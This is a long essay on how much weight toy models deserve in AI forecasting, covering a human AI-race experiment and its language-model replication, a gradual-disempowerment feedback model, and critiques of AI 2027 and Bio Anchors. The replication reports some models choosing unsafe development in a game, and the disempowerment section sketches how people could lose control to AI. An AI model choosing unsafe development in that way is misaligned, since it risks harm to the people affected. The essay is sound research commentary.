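Researchers can test part of a race model by giving people its payoffs and watching what they do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing one other company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

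| Player's choice | Steps forward | Payoff if rival is Safe | Payoff if rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their round payoffs and faced no setback.

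Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum. But both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, differing by 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers then added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and each of the others was about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant.

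So the level of risk may have mattered a little, but the comparison with the 10% group is weak because the three groups played at different times and differed in who took part. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

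The payoffs help explain why the maximum made so little difference. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize. With the 90% maximum, this player's risk of a setback is only 10%, and expected earnings are 99, compared with 109 with the 10% maximum. The incentive to choose Unsafe once is therefore almost as strong in the most dangerous version of the game as in the least dangerous one.

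Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their behaviour either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. If a player who had just chosen Safe otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise that chance to about 65%. In the preregistered form of the analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe anyway.

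The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and a fifth in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The researchers planned none of these comparisons in advance. They attribute the effect to fear of falling behind, but a simpler explanation is that a player who expects to lose faces no setback and earns 1.4 more in every round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does.

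Fernández Domingos and Han also built a small evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the main reference setting, the model produces 99% unsafe play with the 10% maximum, 98% with the 60% maximum and 2% with the 90% maximum. The human figures were 64%, 56% and 56%, without the model's sharp drop at the 90% maximum. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the model and got a better fit by making players copy success much less reliably and experiment more. This is consistent with Rodrik's remark that economists rarely reject a model. The adjusted model describes the data reasonably well, but it has not yet passed a test on data its builders had not seen.

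### The same game with language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%.

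Most of the models also varied much less than people did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time with the 10% maximum and almost never with the 90% maximum, which is closer to the sharp switch in the evolutionary model than to anything people did. Some of this uniformity is expected, because 60 runs of one model with one prompt vary less than 340 different people.

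Small changes in the prompt had large effects. The researchers tried six descriptions of the company's executive, from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model that received all six. Among people, measured attitude to risk had made almost no difference.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven main models are probably better at this, but the researchers did not check.

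The effect of falling behind also depended on the prompt. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With the descriptions most favourable to risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The reversal may only reflect who gets into the lead, since players who choose Unsafe move faster. Inferring the effect of position from the human data runs into the same problem.

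### What the games can show about companies and states

A laboratory game can test a model's assumptions about behaviour. If people who face the same payoffs as in the model don't act as its equilibrium predicts, we should trust the model's thresholds less, even if they follow correctly from the assumptions. The human experiment is evidence of this kind, and it gives reason to doubt any race model in which a modest change in private risk makes players suddenly switch from reckless to cautious.

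The game can't show whether real developers face those payoffs. Its participants played for a few pounds and could not talk, sign agreements or inspect each other's work. Companies have boards, customers and regulators, and states can threaten one another or negotiate. The danger also differs, because a setback in the experiment hurts only the winner, while a disaster in the race-to-the-precipice model harms every team. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how people behave when their recklessness endangers others, which is the main concern about an AI race.

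The language-model version resembles decision-making by company leaders even less. It might be directly relevant if companies let AI agents make decisions about safety, but a short description had a large effect on the results, which suggests that the agents' instructions would matter more than the game.

Observers of real companies can use the games to decide what to look for. An observer could record how many weeks each company spends testing a model before release, and check whether this falls after a rival's release or when the company is behind. If companies cut testing after a rival's release whether or not they are behind, rules that make rivals' safety work visible would be more promising than help for companies that are behind. The observer would have to allow for differences between companies, since one that always tests little might also react quickly to rivals.

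### Unmeasured links in gradual disempowerment

Some AI researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, politics and culture without any single disaster. If companies need fewer workers, governments may depend less on taxing wages and have less reason to listen to voters. Voters might then fail to get laws that protect their incomes. If machines produce most of what people read and watch, people could also become less able to object.

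The argument depends on how strongly a loss in one area spreads to the others. A minimal model shows how much. Suppose that people directly lose 10 points of economic influence, and that each area also loses *k* times the combined losses of the other two:

loss in an area = direct loss + *k* × (losses in the other two areas).

| Strength of the links, *k* | Economic loss | Political loss | Cultural loss |
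|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.45 | 37.9 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 0.5 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

When *k* is 0.1, the links hardly matter, and when it is 0.5, the losses keep compounding until something outside the model stops them. Nobody has measured *k*, so the table is not a forecast, but it does show how precise a measurement would have to be. A measurement with an error of 0.05 could distinguish a *k* of 0.1 from one of 0.4, but not a serious loss from a runaway one.

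In reality each link would have its own strength, and an observer would need to measure both directions. If a point of lost economic influence costs *a* points of political influence, and a point of lost political influence costs *b* points of economic influence, the original economic loss grows by a factor of

1/(1 − *ab*).

If *a* is 0.8, this factor is 1.09 when *b* is 0.1 and 5 when *b* is 1. Someone who knew *a* exactly would still know little about the outcome and should measure *b* next.

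To estimate *a*, an observer could compare how closely policy follows public opinion under governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens' work, and under other governments. To estimate *b*, the observer could study what happens to wages and public services after voters lose power. Past cases may mislead, though, because even oil states needed soldiers, officials and other workers. AI that could replace all of them might make the links much stronger than any in the historical record.

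### Choosing which hypotheses to test

The main objection to the hypothesis-only view is that choosing what to test already directs money and attention. Researchers can't investigate everything, so pursuing a hypothesis suggested by a model leaves less time for others. The race experiment with human participants is an example. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gave Han a grant to study safety in a rapid AI race. Race models had influenced spending before anyone knew whether people behave as they do in the models.

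Models can also narrow what people consider. In 2004, Rubinstein asked Israeli students to advise a company on how many of its 196 workers to keep during a recession. Profits would be highest if it kept 100, but it would still make a small profit if it kept everyone. Among mathematics students, 16% recommended keeping 100 when the likely profits were shown in a table, and about 75% did when almost the same figures were given as a formula. The formula contained no new reason to dismiss anyone, but it seems to have made the problem look like an exercise in maximising profit. A race model could similarly lead researchers to study how competitors provoke one another and overlook how they cooperate.

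Defenders of the view can reply that a test costs far less than a policy. Fernández Domingos and Han paid each participant at most £7, so the 340 who finished received no more than about £2,400 in total, though the researchers' time surely cost more. Suppose a policy costs $1 billion and brings $5 billion in benefits if the mechanism in a model is real, but nothing otherwise. Without a test, the policy is worth adopting only if the mechanism has more than a 20% chance of being real. A reliable $1 million test is worth running if the chance is above 0.025%.

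This reply justifies giving a model much more influence over research than over policy, but it doesn't justify giving the model no weight. Someone who thought the mechanism had no chance of being real would have no reason to run the test. The arithmetic also holds only if the test is reliable and finishes in time. A cheap online game is not a reliable test of a claim about AI companies. The companies' internal records would be better evidence, but much harder to get.

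Time may be the harder condition to meet. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their plan in May 2024 and released their results in July 2026. At that pace, a similar study begun in December 2026 would finish in early 2029, well after AI Futures' forecasters expect AI to fully automate AI research. Some tests are much faster. A survey asking developers whether they would be safer if their own company stopped could take a few weeks, and would help show which race models apply to them.

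## The view that toy models should be heavily discounted

Critics who want toy models heavily discounted say that an untested model should barely change anyone's beliefs. Its builder chose the assumptions, could usually have chosen others, and can't control which assumptions readers remember. People can also quote its conclusion on the day it appears, weeks before even a quick survey could be finished.

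### Chameleons and incredible certitude

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, has made this case against his own field. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes how economists give models credit that their assumptions don't justify. An earlier version, published in Spanish as *Camaleones* (2014), starts from the fact that a reasonably skilled theorist can produce a very wide range of results by choosing suitable assumptions. Pfleiderer compares this to keeping only the data that support a desired result. Choosing assumptions this way need not be dishonest, since a modeller can work backwards from a conclusion without noticing.

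If theorists could have modeled a claim just as easily were it false, the model's existence is no evidence for the claim. Theorists have built race models that support opposing claims. A lobbyist can cite Gan to argue that a larger prize makes a race more dangerous, or *Racing to Ruin* to argue the opposite.

Pfleiderer has no objection to "bookshelf" models, which only work out what follows from a set of assumptions. But he thinks anyone who uses one to give advice should first check its critical assumptions against what people already know. For example, a model in which all bidders are identical and equally well informed is no guide to a real auction of radio spectrum, and people can reject it without a statistical test. He calls a model a "chameleon" when its users offer it as a guide to policy but defend it as only a theoretical exercise once someone questions its assumptions.

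A passage that Foss (2014) quotes in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* describes how this happens. An author, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Other people write that "Q shows that X", and readers start to treat X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic attacks the assumptions, X's defenders answer that every model has unrealistic assumptions, or that X should be taken seriously until data refute it. The abstract of the race-to-the-precipice paper already omits the exceptions to its result on information.

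Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, is more concerned with false precision. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he argues that policy analysts regularly express certainty about predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions or leaps of logic. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats his list of the practices responsible, including "conventional certitude" (a prediction that people generally accept although it may be false) and "media overreach" (premature or exaggerated reporting). Manski thinks an impatient public rewards simple analyses with unequivocal recommendations. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he considers the excuses for expressing such certainty and concludes that they have some appeal in limited contexts at most.

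A modeller can partly answer Manski's criticism by publishing a range instead of a single number, but this doesn't answer Pfleiderer's, because the whole range still comes from one set of equations, as it did in von Foerster's population forecast.

### How AI 2027 turned task length into a date

The most detailed criticism of this kind in AI is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. AI Futures had released AI 2027 that April with five research supplements. titotal examined the timelines supplement and its roughly 300 lines of code.

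The timelines model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extends the trend in AI systems' 80% time horizons. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR had measured this by timing people on a set of software tasks and testing AI systems on the same tasks. The forecasters set the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every 4.5 months.

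Each forecaster then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, getting from 15 minutes to the first threshold takes about ten doublings, and getting to the second takes a little over sixteen. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is about 45 months for Jurkovic's threshold and 73 months for Lifland's.

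The forecasters gave this exponential case a 45% probability. They gave another 45% to a "superexponential" case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a case in which doublings slow down. The model then adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. Finally, it shortens the wait in every case, because AI is expected to speed up research along the way. In Lifland's version, the speed-up rises from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives.

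A computer repeats the calculation many times with parameters drawn from ranges. Lifland's parameters gave a median date of August 2027.

### A curve with a fixed end point

titotal's first major objection concerns the superexponential case. If the first doubling takes time *T*, and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α.

As *n* grows, this approaches *T*/α = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI research. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects that date. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach the two thresholds from three starting points.

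| Starting horizon | 1.5-month threshold, exponential | 1.5-month threshold, superexponential | 10-year threshold, exponential | 10-year threshold, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 | 29 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 second | 89 | 39 | 117 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 | 45 | 234 | 45 |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second would reach either threshold in under four years. When a Reddit user ran the published code with this starting value, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

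AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) accepts the algebra. It argues that the ease of doubling depends on what AI can already do, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then be 36 doublings further back on the same curve. Its next doubling would take 16 years, and it would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

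This is a reasonable answer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the realistic question about the starting horizon is whether it was 15 minutes or only a few minutes. Halving it to 7.5 minutes delays the result by at most five months, with or without the longer first doubling.

A more serious problem, visible in the formula, is that the superexponential date depends mostly on *T* and α. The original model fixed α at 10% in every run. At 5%, the 10-year threshold is 51 months away, and at 15% it is 28 months away. Lifland later estimated how much easier doublings become, without knowing what his answers would imply for the model. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied an α of about 7%, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. With a *T* of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months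 at 7% and after 15 months at 30%.

Varying α still leaves the shape of the curve fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, points out that a growth-explosion model can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time to go around its feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. Otherwise growth can be faster than exponential and still have no end point. If no doubling in the AI 2027 model could take less than three months, perhaps because developers need that long to train a new system, the end point would disappear and the 10-year threshold would be 52 months away instead of 37. Drawing *T* and α at random would never show this, because every run uses an equation with no minimum doubling time.

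### Weak support for the curve

titotal also found little reason to believe in the superexponential curve. One of the forecasters' arguments was that companies had become quicker to release models after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way. If older models waited longer for release, the models themselves improved more slowly than their release dates suggest. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

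They also cited METR's finding that the doubling time was about 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with 7 months since 2019. But METR had warned that this could be a one-time gain from training AI to work as an agent. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for AI that learns from examples, because far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

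The AI Futures Project now bases its case for superexponential growth mainly on where progress ends. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. So if such an AI will ever exist, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The group concedes that its thinking was underdeveloped in 2025, but now says it should have given the superexponential case more than 45% weight.

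The argument gives a good reason to expect the curve to bend somewhere, but it doesn't show that the bend starts at 15 minutes. Lifland's own intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months. If doublings take a constant 4.5 months until AI can do one-week tasks, and each takes 10% less time after that, the 10-year threshold is 60 months away instead of 37. The choice of where the bend starts therefore changes the date by nearly two years, and there is almost no evidence for making it.

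### Differences between the code and the write-up

The forecasters preferred a second version of the model, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and adds the time AI would need to gain the abilities it still lacked. The write-up presented an S-shaped curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, that put this date between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% probability.

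titotal found that the code never used this curve. Each forecaster had entered a range by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first called the omission a falsehood, then apologised after learning that the write-up did list the ranges, but still thought that readers would get the wrong impression. The forecasters said that the curve had informed their ranges. They clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

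The curve also depended on a guess about where it would level off, because the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about this. The forecasters assumed a maximum score of 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best human. When titotal fitted the maximum to the data by computer instead, AI had already nearly reached the fitted value. titotal didn't believe this result either, but it shows that the maximum could not be determined from the data.

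An error in the code made the median date nine months earlier than intended. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it put the speed of AI research in 2022 at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 should mean no help from AI. The code had filled in the speed-up between its starting and final values incorrectly. At the halfway point it used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the parts above 1, which gives a speed of 1.9.

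Most readers saw a curve that the model had not produced. The graph on the AI 2027 website was meant to show each doubling as 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. The forecasters later found that a bug had given the graph the wrong shape even for 15%. By then Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI 2027 story, and Kokotajlo had both told readers that new METR results fit the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

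AI Futures apologised for the bug. It also pointed out that the model's central path was lower than the published curve in 2025, so if the graph had shown the real model, the new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines. That seems correct, but readers had no way to know it.

### Several curves through the same data

METR's data set had only 11 points. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to it, and both followed the points closely. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points matter, and endorsed none of them.

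| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gradually, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
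| Progress levels off at 10-hour tasks | Never | Never |

This part of the critique is probably the best argument for a heavy discount, because fixing the bugs would not answer it. The data rule out very few stories, so the forecast date depends mainly on which one the modeler chooses. The forecasters liked this part and said it would have fit on their own blog.

Five of the six curves reach the lower threshold by 2031, but this agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. According to titotal, most of the curves are based on the assumptions that current trends will continue and that METR's tasks are a reasonable measure of progress. An AI could do very well on those tasks and still lack something that a good researcher needs.

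### What the forecasters changed and what they maintained

AI Futures paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, along with a few improvements by the forecasters, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Measured from April 2025, the model's median wait for a superhuman coder nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55, largely because two outsiders checked the work. A heavy discount protects people from errors that nobody has found yet. Suppose a reader had expected a superhuman coder in 10 years and combined that estimate with the model's on a logarithmic scale, giving the model a weight of one fifth. The corrections would move the combined estimate from 7.5 years to 8.6, while someone who took the model at face value would have gone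 from 2.3 years to 4.6. But the reader who discounted the model would also have reacted very little to a correct warning.

The forecasters still thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 had been a serious possibility. They also rejected titotal's standard that a model needs strong conceptual or empirical support before anyone uses it to make decisions. They argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that modelling combined with vibes is better than vibes alone. Lifland gives the example of law school, which has a high initial cost and pays off over decades, so it makes less sense if AGI is coming soon.

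The AI 2027 model only partly fits Pfleiderer's description of a chameleon. The website presented the scenario as a best guess informed by trend extrapolation and other evidence. After the critique, the forecasters added a notice to the timelines supplement that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They didn't use this apparent retreat to protect their assumptions from criticism. They had offered to pay critics from the beginning, corrected errors even though this weakened their headline result, and continued to argue that people should use the model in decisions.

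### How far the date travelled

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to its authors' figures, quoted by titotal, and 166,000 watched their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and a YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027.

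AI Futures Project replied that the scenario had gone viral but the timelines model had not. This is true, and it supports the worry that numbers spread without their assumptions. Millions of people saw the year 2027, but few can have known that it depended partly on a 45% weight for one curve. The forecasters' own medians were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that their medians were somewhat later than 2027, which had been their single most likely year.

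### Plans that don't depend on a date

titotal offers no rival forecast, and recommends plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" while avoiding actions that would be disastrous if they turned out to be based on a mistake. For the adviser in the earlier example, who can lobby now or build expertise, the robust plan is to split the time. It never had the highest expected value, but it has the best worst case, so a cautious adviser might choose it.

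How much this caution loses depends on the chance of early arrival. If the chance is 31%, splitting the time loses only about 0.5 compared with the best alternative. If it is 60%, the loss is 2.8. An adviser who refuses to estimate the chance can still split the time for protection, but cannot tell how large the loss is.

The forecasters agree that robust plans are usually a good idea, but say that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on. It could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, or that AI company executives who expect it very soon should be given some weight. These call for different plans. Mowshowitz also objects that people can't postpone their decisions until the models meet a physicist's standards. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident.

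titotal's advice is most useful where a robust plan costs little, as when a person keeps some savings while changing careers. Where early and late AI call for incompatible actions, somebody has to judge how likely each is.

### Naam's argument from measured trends

Sceptics of toy models often prefer to look at what researchers have measured. The futurist Ramez Naam took this approach in September 2026 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which argued against an imminent intelligence explosion. He expected AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he argued that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive gains in AI's abilities bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to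 be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

That estimate can be translated into a rate of progress. In the feedback equation, a loop with a fraction *s* of the strength it needs to sustain itself multiplies long-run growth by

1/(1 − *s*).

Naam's estimate puts *s* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. The 5-to-10-fold figure also comes from a model, and Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, thought the case necessarily rested on many assumptions. Anyone who discounts toy models heavily should therefore discount this figure too, and rely more on the measurements behind it.

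Soon afterward, in November, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. This is evidence against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, at least at one leading company, but it is weaker evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimates, its help made progress 1.8 times as fast, so *s* is about 0.44. If AI caused less than half, as Tadepalli calculates, *s* is below a third.

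If METR is right, the loop may be two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but still less than half as strong as it would need to be. This conversion assumes that the faster pace will last. A burst of easy improvements could make the loop look stronger than it is, and *s* could rise as AI takes over more of the research. Naam acknowledged the possibility of being wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data are needed.

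## How models, experts and trend lines have done at forecasting AI

Anyone who discounts a toy model gives more weight to something else, usually expert judgment or a measured trend. Enough AI forecasts have come due since 2020 to allow a rough comparison of how the three have done. All three have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though by very different amounts. The best-known scenario, AI 2027, on the whole predicted faster progress than actually occurred.

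### The biological-anchors report

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s came from a model. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, asked Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive. The foundation had about $20 billion, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, so a lot of money could depend on her answer.

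In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches a human brain. The estimates came from biological reference points, or anchors, such as the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, or the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Cotra then calculated when a developer could afford that much, using

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.

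Cotra's Bio Anchors report produced a forecast centred on the 2050s. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that the report was right about most things except the date. Cotra correctly expected larger training runs to keep producing better AI, predicted the current boom, and was right on most points that critics disputed at the time. But most forecasters now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

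A wrong growth rate can explain an error of this size. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every 2.5 years reduces the computation needed 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. Even halving every 14 months, the slow end of Epoch's range, reduces it about 380-fold. The equation was reasonable, but it multiplies its inputs, so an error in one growth rate compounds every year.

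The starting point was also doubtful. Cotra estimated that algorithms at the time were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, points out that this figure came partly from comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most such comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020.

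In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. The original report would have served funders well if they used it to decide whether human-level AI was plausible within a few decades, but not if they postponed spending because its median was thirty years away.

### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 contained dozens of dated predictions. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and concluded in February that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They also found that most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

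The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, such as benchmarks or revenue. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse measure. With newer data, they raised their own estimate to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

The table compares AI 2027 with a survey of forecasters about 2025 and a later expert panel on the few questions where this is possible. The dates for the 80% time horizon assume a starting value of 15 minutes in March 2025 and use the scenario's superexponential curve without any speed-up from AI research.

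| Question | AI 2027 | Survey or panel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% in mid-2025 | 88% at the end of 2025 | 74.5% in mid-2025, 81% at the end of the year |
| Revenue | $18 billion a year for OpenAI | About half the true total for the leading companies | About $20 billion a year for OpenAI |
| 80% time horizon reaches three hours | About May 2026 | End of 2026 | April 2026 |

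Everyone was too optimistic about the coding test, while AI 2027 was closer on revenue and time horizons. Three questions are too few to establish that one source is generally better. A single figure for the scenario's pace is misleading, because AI 2027 overestimated progress on some measures and slightly underestimated it on others.

Lifland and Kokotajlo turned the pace into a forecast by lengthening the timeline of AI 2027. The scenario runs from April 2025 to the end of 2027, and AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during the last year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that final stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the stage to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

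### A year of revised dates

By then, the group's December 2025 model had already moved the forecast date for full automation of coding three to five years later. During 2026, the dates moved earlier again. These are two forecasters' median forecasts for the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
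|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision was based partly on new data and partly on Kokotajlo's impression of one model. AI Futures added new AI models to the data, switched to METR's updated set of tasks, and found a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

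A simple exponential shows how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 could do one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from one-hour tasks to three-year tasks takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another six months. About three quarters of the change therefore came from data on the trend, and the rest from a judgment about what an automated coder must be able to do.

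That requirement was one reason for adding other methods in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The forecasters preferred coding uplift because it has a clearer endpoint, and they used company revenue as a third method. They also made the model simulate the training a company must do before applying a software improvement, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

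All the revisions in 2026 went in the same direction. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. Counting the one in November, three revisions in a row went the same way. This would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the group adjusted too slowly.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a measurement made from inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access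 to its AI models.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

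When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling isn't real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The difference matters when applying the result to the whole industry, because 1.4 is much closer to what forecasters had expected.

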